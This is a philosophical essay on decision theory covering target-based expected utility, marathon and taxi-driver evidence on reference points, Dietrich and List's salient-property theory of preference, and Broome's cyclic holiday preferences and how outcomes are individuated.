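Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that this works in general for preferences over lotteries that satisfy the usual axioms. We can rescale utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and they rise as outcomes get better. The probability that an uncertain target T is no higher than an outcome x behaves in the same way. So we can always invent a target for which U(x) = P(T ≤ x), where U(x) is the utility of x. If X is the uncertain result of an act, and X and T are independent, then

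expected utility of the act = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T).

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. An agent who satisfies those axioms acts as if she were maximizing her chance of meeting an uncertain target.

This reading of expected utility requires the target to be independent of the gamble. A 5 percent return may be good enough when inflation is low but not when it is high, so an investor's target may rise in the same circumstances in which one of his portfolios does well. His utility for 5 percent then depends on the state of the economy, and a single utility function for returns no longer describes his preferences. He could fix this by measuring his returns after inflation, or by setting a separate target for each state.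 *Benchmarking real-valued acts* (Castagnoli and LiCalzi, 2006) gives axioms for a more general theory, in which the target may depend on the same events as the gamble, and treats expected utility as the special case in which the two are independent.

The result is a mathematical equivalence, so it doesn't show that everyone with coherent preferences really has a goal. We can invent a target for any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, even one who has never thought about targets. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target might be a threshold the agent cannot identify exactly, what she would expect to get by declining the gamble, or what someone in her position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these completely convinces them.

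The indebted gambler's target depends on a fact, the amount she owes. If she finds the lender's note and learns that the debt is $100, her preferences over outcomes should change, and she should stop giving $300 a higher utility than $100. If an analyst had invented the target just to redescribe her utilities, she would have no such fact to learn. In many ordinary cases, it is hard to tell whether a person has a real target or only one an analyst has invented. Bordley and LiCalzi mention people whose goal is to be successful but who do not know what combination of money, leisure and culture would count as success. Such a person may be uncertain about a standard she already has, or she may have no standard until she chooses one.

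Glenn Shafer, a statistician who developed a theory of evidence based on degrees of belief, thinks that people generally do have to choose. According to the review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2019), he starts by doubting that utilities exist before anyone asks for them. To say how much a new car is worth to me, I have to consider how likely I am to lose my license or become too ill to drive. My utility for the car is therefore already an average over later outcomes, and it may not agree with the utilities I would give if I described those outcomes in detail. Shafer proposes that agents base their decisions on goals instead. He defines a goal as a set of possible outcomes that the agent decides to value whatever else happens.

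In the simplest version, an act gains a point for every goal it guarantees and loses a point for every goal it rules out. The agent may also give the goals different weights. Suppose the gambler has no debt but has the goals of leaving with at least $100, at least $200 and at least $300, which she weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Leaving with $200 achieves the first two goals, so it is worth 0.5, and leaving with $300 is worth 1. These numbers match the middle column of the table, but here they reflect how much she cares about each goal, not how likely each debt is. When she has a definite probability for every outcome, Shafer's method leads to the same choices as maximizing expected utility with these numbers.

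The two methods give different results when her evidence is too weak for definite probabilities. Suppose her evidence supports to degree 0.5 that an act will achieve a goal and to degree 0.2 that it will not, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. If the goal has a weight of 1, the act scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. She does not have to divide the uncommitted part between success and failure.

Shafer's goals still require trade-offs, because someone has to set the weights. The requirement to value each goal whatever else happens is also demanding. Wellman and Doyle object to planning systems in which each goal adds a fixed amount of utility, arguing that people who state goals rarely mean anything so strong. The monkey, for example, may value bananas much less if it has just eaten. Making "bananas while hungry" the goal could address this, but an agent who needs a separate goal for every combination loses most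 of the simplicity that made goals attractive.

### Runners and taxi drivers

Real people seem to treat some outcomes as thresholds. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) looked for such thresholds in more than nine million marathon finishing times. They found that significant numbers of runners bunch at round times such as four hours. If runners cared equally about every minute, we would expect the number of finishers to vary smoothly from one minute to the next. Allen and colleagues attribute the bunching partly to planning and partly to changes of effort near the finish line. They report that peer effects, official pacesetters and explicit rewards, such as qualifying for the Boston Marathon, cannot account for it.

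One explanation is prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which holds that people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and that losses matter more to them than gains of the same size. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare use an example in which a gain of x has value √x and a loss of x has value −2√x. For a runner whose reference point is four hours, with x measured in minutes, improving from 4:01 to 4:00 raises the value from −2 to 0, while improving from 4:00 to 3:59 raises it only from 0 to 1. If the effort of running a minute faster near the end reduces value by 1.5, she should make that effort to finish in 4:00 instead of 4:01, but not to finish in 3:59 instead of 4:00. If many runners were like her, finishing times would cluster at four hours.

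Runners with a yes-or-no goal would also produce a cluster, since they gain a fixed amount by beating four hours and nothing by going faster. But they would have no reason to hurry once four hours was out of reach, whereas under prospect theory 4:10 is still better than 4:20. The cluster alone doesn't show whether value jumps at the target or the worth of each further minute changes there. Allen and colleagues found that the basic shape of the distribution fits prospect theory with parameter values estimated in laboratory experiments, but they also fitted other models of reference dependence. Runners' ratings of their satisfaction with times above and below their personal goals are more informative about which change occurs, and they suggest both a jump at the goal and a greater sensitivity to falling short.

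Bunching is evidence that the trade-off between effort and time changes near a round number for at least some runners. It does not show that a runner thinks 3:59 is much better than 4:01. She may have chosen four hours as a target because it helps her keep a steady pace. Allen and Dechow (2019), in *Do males differ from females in the way they set and meet goals*, found that men focus more than women on beating round times, and that a round-number goal seems to help men perform better. These men were more likely to run at a constant pace and to have energy left to speed up at the end. A runner could adopt such a target simply to run as fast as she can, then give it up without regret once it stopped helping. Bunching also does not show whether it is rational to care about round numbers.

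Economists have disagreed about whether taxi drivers have daily earnings targets. Many drivers choose when to end their shifts, and some days are busier than others. Suppose a driver stops whenever he has made $200. He works ten hours on a day when he earns $20 an hour and eight hours on a day when he earns $25 an hour, for a total of $400. If he worked nine hours each day, he would earn $405 in the same eighteen hours, and he could earn even more by working longer on the busy day. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that drivers will work more when hourly earnings are temporarily high, whereas drivers with a daily target would work less.

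Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, tested these predictions on three samples of drivers. In two of the three, drivers worked significantly fewer hours when hourly earnings were higher. Among inexperienced drivers, hours fell by roughly 1 percent when hourly earnings rose by 1 percent, as expected with a fixed income target. Henry Farber (2005), in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, objected that the earlier study calculated the daily wage by dividing income by hours, so overstating the length of a shift would also understate its wage. Farber instead examined whether drivers stopped after each fare, and found that this depended mainly on how long they had already worked and only slightly on how much they had earned.

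He later obtained records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), he reported that drivers generally worked more when earnings were higher, whether or not they could have expected the increase. Few drivers showed the pattern Camerer and colleagues had described, of working much less when earnings were higher. New drivers who responded least to higher earnings were more likely to quit, and those who stayed soon learned to work more when it paid more.

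But drivers may have targets that move. In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, Neil Thakral and Linh Tô (2021) found that drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, and that recent earnings had a strong effect while earnings from earlier in the shift had a much weaker one. They explain this by a target that adjusts with a delay. A driver who has an unexpectedly good morning expects more by the afternoon, so he keeps working. If the same money arrives late in the shift, his target has not yet adjusted and he goes home. This would explain why income could seem unimportant when researchers looked only at the day's total.

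A moving target also makes the theory harder to test, because an economist who sees only when drivers stop has to infer the target from the same behavior it is supposed to explain. Thakral and Tô reduce this problem by requiring the target to adjust to earnings according to a fixed rule, so that data on the timing of fares can contradict the theory. Asking drivers for their targets at the start of a shift would also help. But if a driver announces a target of $200 and works past it, he may have raised his target or may never have cared much about it, and we can't determine which from his hours alone.

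## Four cakes and preferences built from salient properties

Like Thakral and Tô's moving targets, preferences in Dietrich and List's theory change according to a fixed rule. The properties a person considers can change from one situation to the next, but her ranking of combinations of properties stays the same. If Dietrich and List are right, her preferences over outcomes can change even when her beliefs and her trade-offs between properties do not.

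### One relation behind four rankings

In the example, a person chooses among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. A property is salient if she focuses on it when she forms her preferences, and her motivational state is the set of properties salient for her. If only sweetness and health can be salient, there are four possible states. She may focus on both, on sweetness alone, on health alone, or on neither.

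In each state, all that matters about a cake is which salient properties it has. When only sweetness is salient, the two sweet cakes both amount to {sweet}, and the other two amount to the empty combination, ∅. The person compares these combinations using her weighing relation, which is a fixed ranking of combinations of properties. In the example, it is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > ∅.

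Let M be her motivational state, and let M(x) be the set of properties in M that x has. Then

x ≽ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y),

where ≽ stands for weak preference and ≥ for the weighing relation. This rule gives a ranking of the cakes in every state:

| Cake | Both salient | Only sweetness | Only health | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweet, healthy** | {sweet, healthy}: 1st | {sweet}: joint 1st | {healthy}: joint 1st | ∅: all level |
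| **Not sweet, healthy** | {healthy}: 2nd | ∅: joint last | {healthy}: joint 1st | ∅: all level |
| **Sweet, unhealthy** | {sweet}: 3rd | {sweet}: joint 1st | ∅: joint last | ∅: all level |
| **Not sweet, unhealthy** | ∅: 4th | ∅: joint last | ∅: joint last | ∅: all level |

The person prefers the healthy cake without sugar to the sweet unhealthy one if she is thinking about health, but not if she is thinking only about sweetness. Her preference can change without her learning anything new about the cakes. Similarly, someone may enjoy rich food until he gets gallstones and afterwards consider only whether food is healthy.

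People can sometimes foresee such changes. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he expects that the tempting properties of wine would become salient inside and reverse his preference. If his preferences changed only when he learned something new, he would not need this precaution.

### Two axioms and a theorem

A single weighing relation exists for anyone whose preferences meet two conditions. Axiom 1 requires her to be indifferent between alternatives that have the same salient properties:

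if M(x) = M(y), then x ~ y in state M.

Axiom 2 concerns what happens when more properties become salient. Her preference between two alternatives must not change if neither of them has any of the new properties. In symbols, if M′ contains M, and neither x nor y has any property that is in M′ but not in M, then

x ≽ y in state M if and only if x ≽ y in state M′.

Suppose she is thinking only of sweetness and prefers the sweet unhealthy cake to the unhealthy one without sugar. If she then starts to think of health as well, she must keep this preference, because neither cake is healthy.

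*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) discusses a possible counterexample. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. Then whether a restaurant serves Bordeaux becomes salient to him. This gives him a more refined attitude to food, and he now prefers the organic restaurant, even though neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, having sophisticated food, must also have become salient, and that the organic restaurant has it.

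Theorem 1 assumes that the possible states are closed under intersection. This means that if M and M′ are possible states, so is the state in which only the properties they share are salient. On that assumption, someone's preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if a single weighing relation generates them in every state.

We can easily check that preferences generated by a weighing relation satisfy the axioms. For the other direction, we try to construct the relation from her preferences. Let S ≥ T if she finds some x at least as good as some y in a state M where M(x) = S and M(y) = T. This definition fails if, in another state M′, two other alternatives x′ and y′ have M′(x′) = S and M′(y′) = T but she ranks them the opposite way. To show that this cannot happen, let N be the state that contains only the properties M and M′ share.

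1. Every property in S and T belongs to both M and M′, so x and y still amount to S and T in N.
2. Going from N to M therefore adds only properties that x and y lack. By Axiom 2, she ranks x and y the same way in N as in M. For the same reason, she ranks x′ and y′ the same way in N as in M′.
3. In N, x and x′ both amount to S, and y and y′ both amount to T. By Axiom 1, she is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′.
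4. By transitivity, she ranks x and y the same way as x′ and y′.

The theorem fails without the assumption that N is a possible state. We can adapt an abstract example from Dietrich and List to three cakes, one sweet and healthy, one sweet and cheap, and one with none of these properties. When sweetness and health are salient, the person prefers the sweet, cheap cake to the cake with none, so {sweet} must rank above ∅. When sweetness and cheapness are salient, she prefers the cake with none to the sweet, healthy one, so {sweet} must rank below ∅. No weighing relation fits these preferences, yet they can satisfy both axioms as long as sweetness is never salient on its own.

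A stronger condition, Axiom 3, is that her preference between two alternatives must not change when the newly salient properties are ones that both have or both lack. By Theorem 2, if every subset of a possible state is also a possible state, her preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 3 if and only if a separable weighing relation generates them. A relation is separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which one ranks higher. The original cake ranking is separable, and we can get it by giving health a weight of 2 and sweetness a weight of 1, then adding up the weights of the properties in each combination.

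Not everyone's tastes work like this. Someone might like sugar in an unhealthy cake but think it spoils a healthy one, so that her weighing relation is

{healthy} > {sweet, healthy} > {sweet} > ∅.

When only sweetness is salient, she prefers the sweet, healthy cake to the healthy one without sugar. When health becomes salient too, she reverses this preference, although both cakes are healthy. The reversal violates Axiom 3 but not Axiom 2. Dietrich and List generally defend only Axiom 2, the weaker of the two, because they want to allow for preferences like hers.

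A weighing relation can also contain a cycle even if the person's preferences are transitive in every state. Dietrich and List imagine three cars, each with exactly two of the properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. The person's weighing relation may rank {fast} above {big}, {big} above {friendly}, and {friendly} above {fast}. Her preferences never show the whole cycle in a single state, because no car has only one of the properties. If there were three cars, each with a different one of the properties and neither of the others, she would have to rank them when all three properties were salient, and transitivity would rule out the cycle.

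### Can the theory explain anything?

A critic could object to the reply about the organic restaurant, since any change of preference could be explained by claiming that another property had become salient. Dietrich and List answer that the theory makes predictions once we add hypotheses about which states are possible, which observable situations lead to which states, and what the weighing relation is. Together, these hypotheses determine the person's preferences in every situation.

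Even one such hypothesis can have testable consequences. If at most three properties can be salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations of salient properties that an alternative can have. The person's ranking can then have at most eight indifference classes (groups of alternatives she finds equally good). Someone who ranked nine cakes without ties would refute the hypothesis.

This bound is loose. The six outcomes of the marathon differ in whether the runner finishes, whether she is undamaged (has no lasting damage), and whether she is unhurt (has neither damage nor pain). Each outcome has a different combination of these three properties, so the theory allows all 720 ways of ranking the outcomes without ties.

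The theory is more restrictive when we compare different states. There are 24 ways to rank the four cakes without ties when both properties are salient, but once we know the person's ranking in that state, the theory determines her rankings in the other three. An experimenter who could control what she focused on could easily refute it. But it is difficult to find out what is salient for her without inferring it from her preferences.

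Before looking at the data, we should also limit which properties can be salient. Dietrich and List (2016) admit in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that their theory fits any choices if the properties include being this very option in this very situation. They point out that the standard theory has the same problem if we describe outcomes finely enough.

### The polite guest

Some properties of an option depend on what else is available. The economist Amartya Sen described a polite dinner guest who never takes the largest slice of cake and takes the second largest instead. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, he takes the medium one. If the large slice is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the slices explains both choices, because he chooses medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second. But we can explain them if he cares about the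 relational property of not being the largest slice on offer.

Dietrich and List work out a similar example with a basket of fruit. Pauline tries not to take the last fruit of its kind, and otherwise prefers larger fruit. If we call a fruit polite when it is not the last of its kind, her weighing relation is

{big, polite} > {medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {big} > {medium} > {small}.

When the host offers her two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple because she ranks {small, polite} above {big}. If the host adds another big banana, she takes a banana.

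William has the same weighing relation, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners. If the basket also contains a small chocolate-covered pear, only size is salient for him, so he takes the big banana even if it is the last one.

The same properties are always salient for Pauline, although one of them depends on the basket. For William, the basket affects which properties are salient. Dietrich and List suggest that behavior like hers is often sophisticated and that behavior like his often shows limited rationality. But a goal can also change which properties are salient, as the chocolate does for William. The woman crossing the city ignores comfort if her only goal is to be on time, and that isn't weak-willed. We need to know why a person is ignoring a property to judge whether it is rational to ignore it.

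### Red cups and umbrellas

Dietrich and List describe the salient properties of an alternative as the person's motivating reasons. In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts most of their theory. He regards it as a more flexible version of multi-attribute utility theory, but doubts that it is a theory of reasons.

Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. We could predict her preference by assuming that having a red cup is the only salient property and that {red} ranks above ∅. But the color of the cup is not her reason. Schwarz suggests that we could exclude the color by defining a salient property as one that is a reason for her preference. However, we could not then use salience to explain what a reason is, and its connection to attention would be unclear.

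One reply is to swap the cups. If she still chooses the coffee, her choice did not depend on the color. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2013) develops a similar test. Someone who picks the larger of two T-shirts may be picking it because it is blue, so to find out whether size matters to him, we should compare shirts that are as alike as possible in other ways. The test does not help when two properties always go together. If every experienced candidate is old and every inexperienced one is young, we cannot tell from a person's votes whether he likes experience or dislikes youth. We may then have to ask him, and Dietrich and List allow verbal reports as evidence.

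Dietrich and List could also define salience independently of reasons. They consider several accounts, including one on which a property becomes motivating when the person actively focuses on it. This avoids the circularity, but she might focus on the color of a cup without caring about it. On their definition, a proposition is a motivating reason if it is eligible to affect her preferences, but they mention a stricter version on which it must make a difference to them. Under that version, the color could be salient without being a reason, since adding it to a combination would not change that combination's place in her weighing relation.

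Schwarz's other example is a person who carries an umbrella because it is raining. The rain is a good reason to carry it, but if we describe the outcomes in enough detail to include what she cares about, it is raining in both, and she prefers the one with the umbrella because she stays dry. He concludes that the word "reason" has two roles. It can refer to what ultimately matters to a person, such as staying dry, or to a fact that suggests an option will promote what matters, such as the rain. He thinks the theory covers only the first kind of reason.

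Dietrich and List could include the rain as a property of the situation. If the only options are carrying an umbrella and not carrying one, the weighing relation could rank {umbrella, rain} above {rain} but {umbrella} below ∅. This gives the right choices, but it treats a fact about how to stay dry as part of what the agent ultimately values.

A better reply limits the claim to reasons for preferences over outcomes. Rain is a state, like the traffic jam, so it affects preferences over acts rather than outcomes. Dietrich and List's extension of their theory to uncertain prospects allows for this. The objection then shows that their theory does not cover every reason for a choice, but the theory could still be right about where preferences over outcomes come from.

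### Fixed trade-offs and changing goals

A motivational state resembles the set of values that a goal selects, but it consists of the properties a person does consider, while a goal determines which properties she should consider.

Dietrich and List leave room for this normative question. They distinguish the properties that are salient for someone from those that ought to be, and the weighing relation she actually has from those that are acceptable. For example, their theory can explain why a policy maker supports invading a country for its cheap oil without implying that this preference is justified. Kim could use their framework to say that the properties that ought to be salient for an agent are those her goal makes relevant.

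The two theories differ more over trade-offs. Some apparent changes of goal require only a change in what is salient. Dietrich and List give the example of a two-player prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a player's weighing relation ranks combinations by the sum of the salient payoffs. If only her own payoff is salient, she prefers to defect whatever the other player does, because she gets 3 rather than 2 if he cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if he defects. If both payoffs are salient, she prefers to cooperate, because the total is 4 rather than 3 if he cooperates and 3 rather than 2 if he defects. Her weighing relation is the same in both cases, though she may seem to have acquired a new goal.

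The runner's three goals are harder to handle in this way. In terms of the properties defined earlier, finishing damaged is {finishes}, and stopping healthy is {undamaged, unhurt}. If she wants to finish no matter what, {finishes} must rank above {undamaged, unhurt}. If she puts health first, or wants to finish only if she can avoid lasting damage, {finishes} must rank below {undamaged, unhurt}. All three properties can be salient under each goal, because she still uses the less important ones to break ties, and then a single weighing relation can't give both orders.

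One way to avoid the conflict is to say that the goals make different properties salient after all. Suppose that only finishing is salient for a runner who wants to finish at any cost, and that finishing and being undamaged are salient for one who wants to finish unless it causes lasting damage. The first runner prefers finishing damaged to stopping healthy if {finishes} > ∅, and the second has the opposite preference if {undamaged} > {finishes}. One weighing relation can satisfy both conditions. It can also cover a runner who puts health first, if only being undamaged and being unhurt are salient for her. But each runner is then indifferent to everything her goal leaves out. The runner who wants to finish at any cost would not care whether she finished healthy or with permanent damage. If she cares even slightly, the other properties must be salient too, and the conflict returns.

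Another solution is to add properties of the situation. Dietrich and List prove that any model in which salience varies yields the same choices as one in which the same properties are always salient. Their example is Coco, who takes any fruit when there is no chocolate but takes the largest when the smell of chocolate makes him hungry. We can say either that the smell makes size salient, or that size and the presence of chocolate are always salient and he ranks larger fruit higher only in combinations that include chocolate.

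A similar device works for the runner. We can add the properties "she aims to finish at any cost" and "she aims to put health first", and let the weighing relation rank {finishes} above {undamaged, unhurt} when we add the first property to both, and below it when we add the second. This removes the contradiction, but the relation is no longer separable, and it needs another ranking of the six outcomes for every goal she might adopt. The added property doesn't distinguish the outcomes she is comparing, since they all share it. It only determines how she should weigh the other properties, which is what Kim says a goal does.

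A fixed weighing relation also leaves some preferences unexplained. When sweetness and health are both salient, the relation repeats the person's ranking of the four cakes. It explains her other three rankings, but not why she ranks {healthy} above {sweet}. Dietrich and List allow that one could interpret the weighing relation as a more fundamental set of preferences over the alternatives as she perceives them. Kim's theory also offers an explanation of those preferences, at least when she has a goal that determines them.

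Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can change a person's weighing relation. If adopting a goal can change it, their theory is compatible with Kim's. But their theory would then lose much of its predictive power, because we could infer less about her preferences under one goal from her preferences under another.

We can't tell from everyday examples whether trade-offs are stable. The woman seems to weigh punctuality against comfort differently on the way to the museum and on the way to the meeting. But only being late for the meeting keeps her colleagues waiting, and if we include that property, one weighing relation can explain both preferences. Likewise, finishing the Olympic marathon has properties that finishing a practice run lacks.

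To test the theories against each other, we need a case in which the goal changes but the salient properties do not. Suppose a coach persuades the runner to put health first. If he does so by describing how a damaged knee would affect her in ten years, he may have made new properties salient, and her weighing relation may be the same as before. But suppose he mentions nothing she was not already considering, and she agrees to treat this race as one in which health comes first. If her weighing relation is fixed, she should still prefer finishing in pain to stopping healthy, whereas on Kim's theory she should reverse that preference. If she does reverse it, a defender of fixed trade-offs could insist that a new property must have become salient, but would need evidence of this besides the reversal.

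## A holiday choice that runs in a circle and which differences may count

Adding a property to the description of an outcome can make sense of preferences that seem to break the rules, as it did for the polite guest. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, asks where this has to stop. His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. If ≻ stands for strict preference, his preferences are

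home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

### Two ways of staying at home

Transitivity rules out this cycle, yet Maurice has a sensible explanation for each preference. The usual response, which Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines at length, is that we have described the outcomes too coarsely. Maurice doesn't want to be a coward, and he thinks staying at home is cowardly only if he turns down the mountains to do it. (Turning them down for Rome strikes him as cultured.) So staying at home is really two outcomes, and his ranking is

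home, refusing Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home, refusing the mountains.

No outcome appears twice, so the cycle is gone. The cycle also would not arise if he could choose among all three holidays at once. Staying at home would then mean refusing the mountains, so he would put it last and go to Rome.

Unfortunately, we can do the same for preferences that make no sense. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. We can split "Fiat" into "Fiat, refusing Renault" and "Fiat, refusing Volkswagen", and put the first at the top of his ranking and the second at the bottom. This works for any cycle, so if we may split outcomes however we like, no pattern of choices between pairs violates transitivity.

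For Maurice's new ranking to be transitive, he must still prefer staying at home, having refused Rome, to mountaineering. But he can never choose between those two, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home means refusing it. *Ethics out of Economics* (Broome 1999) defines preferences by choices for convenience, and on that definition it is unclear what this extra preference could be.

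A money pump does not restore the requirement's force either. Suppose Maurice has booked the mountaineering trip. He pays a little to switch to Rome, then a little more to stay at home. The dealer then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and is back where he started. His ranking of the four outcomes was transitive throughout. Broome replies that the last offer spoiled the holiday Maurice had paid for, so the dealer cheated him, like someone who steals a man's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović objects that the dealer had no secret knowledge and only made offers, as dealers do in other money pumps. Both seem to be right. Maurice's losses do not show that he is irrational, but then avoiding such losses cannot be the reason to have transitive preferences over finely described outcomes.

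### Broome's remedy

Broome concludes that rationality must limit how finely we may divide outcomes. He calls a difference that makes it rational to prefer one outcome to another a justifier. One way to set the limit is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ by a justifier. Another is to allow any division, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ by a justifier. Broome considers these essentially the same condition.

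The requirement of indifference lets transitivity rule out some preferences. Maurice's ranking of the four outcomes implies that he prefers staying at home and refusing Rome to staying at home and refusing the mountains. If rationality requires him to be indifferent between the two, he is irrational. For Broome, whether it does depends on what is good or bad. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, it makes staying at home worse, so Maurice has a justifier and his preferences are rational. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes Broome's rule to imply that the two stays at home are the same outcome, but this follows only if the cowardice is no reason to prefer one to the other. Herb has no such justifier, since Fiat shares are no worse for having been on a list with Volkswagen.

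"Good" cannot just mean "preferred" here, or Herb's own preferences would supply the justifier. Broome also has a separate reason to distinguish the two. He brushes his teeth thoroughly twice a day, but his dentist has hinted that this wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers something that is worse for him.

Broome calls Humeans moderate if they require preferences to be coherent and extreme if they do not. He argues that the moderate position is unstable. Unless rationality requires indifference between some outcomes, consistency allows any pattern of preferences between things a person can actually choose. But a requirement of indifference forbids a particular preference whatever else the person prefers, and no Humean can accept that. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

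Even someone willing to give up Humeanism may find the remedy hard to apply. In Filipović's variation of the case, Maurice prefers the mountains to home because at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly watching it after refusing to go and see them. If feeling silly makes the holiday worse in a way that justifies his preference, then perhaps Herb's hatred of certain pairings does too. If it doesn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. We seem to need a list of feelings that count, and Broome does not provide one.

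Broome's later work makes it harder to base rational indifference on goodness. *John Broome* (Broome 2023), an annotated list of his publications, describes his view that whether a person is rational depends only on her mind, while what she ought to do also depends on other things. Suppose an avalanche risk that Maurice does not know about makes the mountaineering trip reckless, so that refusing it would not be cowardly. His mind is unchanged, so on this view he is just as rational as before. A justifier would then have to depend on what Maurice believes about his refusal rather than on whether it is cowardly. Broome could still require indifference to differences that could never matter, such as which shares were on a list, but he would have less to say about people who are mistaken about their own circumstances.

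### What a Humean can still require

The philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking whether Maurice cares about the difference between the two stays at home. If Maurice has not noticed that his preferences run in a circle, or has noticed but does not care which holiday he is refusing, Dreier counts him as irrational. If he does care, he should be able to imagine staying at home without the cowardice and say that he would prefer that to mountaineering.

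We can see how much this requires by splitting all three holidays according to what he refuses. His preferences are then

- home, refusing Rome ≻ Rome, refusing home
- Rome, refusing the mountains ≻ mountaineering, refusing Rome
- mountaineering, refusing home ≻ home, refusing the mountains

The six outcomes are all different, so transitivity connects one line to the next only if Maurice is indifferent between two versions of the same holiday. He doesn't care what he refuses in order to go to Rome or to the mountains, so the lines form a chain. Transitivity then requires him to prefer the stay at home at the top of the chain to the one at the bottom, and he does. If he were also indifferent between the two stays at home, his preferences would form a genuine cycle.

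A Humean can therefore keep a requirement with some content by relying only on the indifferences a person already has, not on any she ought to have. Someone with a genuine cycle could still make exactly the same choices as Maurice, so this does not refute Broome, but it does show that the requirement is empty only as a test of choices. A Humean who takes preferences to be judgments, as most philosophers do, can accept that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some decision theorists go further and treat the theory as a way of describing what people believe and want, rather than a standard they might fail to meet.

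Mamou objects that Dreier's test does not always compare the right options. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But she would rather stay at home than go to Rome, because visiting Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She need not prefer any kind of stay at home to the mountains, so she may fail the test that Maurice passes. This is a good objection to using the same test for both of them. In her case the holiday to split is Rome, and the test should be whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou grants that Dreier could amend the test this way, but thinks people would then have to check an implausible number of imaginary comparisons.

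Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that decision theory always assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice is irrational if he says that the three original outcomes capture all that matters to him, but not if he says that he needs four, and he can't say both. Mamou leaves it to a separate theory to determine which description is correct, and he admits that someone could raise Broome's challenge again there. Filipović points out that Herb would insist on four outcomes, since he does care which shares are offered together.

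Philip Pettit's view that we desire outcomes for their properties suggests what such a theory might look like. In an example from Mamou, John would enjoy going to the movies tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, so he desires the prospect under one property and does not desire it under another. Pettit argues that we cannot tell from decision theory alone when two descriptions pick out the same outcome, and that we should decide by looking at the outcomes' properties, guided by our everyday understanding of people. Maurice's two stays at home differ in a property he dislikes, so they are different outcomes.

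This helps separate Maurice from Herb, because a desire about a property usually applies to many situations. If Maurice dislikes cowardice, we would expect him to be uneasy when he fails to stand up to a bully. Herb's dislike of buying a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen need not affect anything else he does. But a person could have a lasting desire that narrow, and nothing in Pettit's view makes it irrational. Mamou also thinks Pettit has not supported his claim that everyday psychology can settle which outcomes are the same.

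### What Maurice is trying to do

Kim also divides outcomes by the agent's values, without any external standard of goodness. But a difference counts only if it matters to a value that the agent's goal selects, so Maurice's dislike of cowardice is not enough by itself to make his two stays at home different outcomes for the purpose of this decision. Whether his preferences are rational depends on what he wants from his holiday:

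| Maurice's goal | Are the two stays at home different? | The ranking he should have | His mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No fear and, if possible, no boredom** | No | home, Rome, mountaineering | Preferring mountaineering to home |
| **The same, as long as he is not a coward** | Yes | home (refusing Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (refusing the mountains) | None |
| **Only to avoid being a coward** | Yes | all level, except home (refusing the mountains), which is last | Preferring home to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering |

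The goal also settles the case of the documentary. Feeling silly makes a difference if and only if Maurice is trying to avoid it, so nobody has to decide whether the feeling is bad enough to be a justifier.

Herb is irrational on this account, which is the right verdict. His only objective is a high return, and Fiat's return does not depend on which other shares he could have bought, so "Fiat" is one outcome. Filipović considers a version in which Herb thinks Italian shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. That is a belief about returns, though a foolish one. But Herb still can't expect Fiat to earn more than Renault, Renault more than Volkswagen, and Volkswagen more than Fiat, because Fiat would then have to earn more than itself.

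Filipović argues that any rule for dividing outcomes faces a dilemma. If the rule depends on the agent's interests, it will be too permissive, because the same interests determine both the division and the ranking of outcomes, so the two will hardly ever conflict. If the rule doesn't depend on his interests, we need a further theory to explain why he should ignore something he cares about. A goal avoids part of this dilemma because it belongs to the agent but leaves out some of the things he cares about, so his ranking can conflict with it. In the first row of the table, Maurice dislikes being a coward as much as ever, but he has set that aside for this decision.

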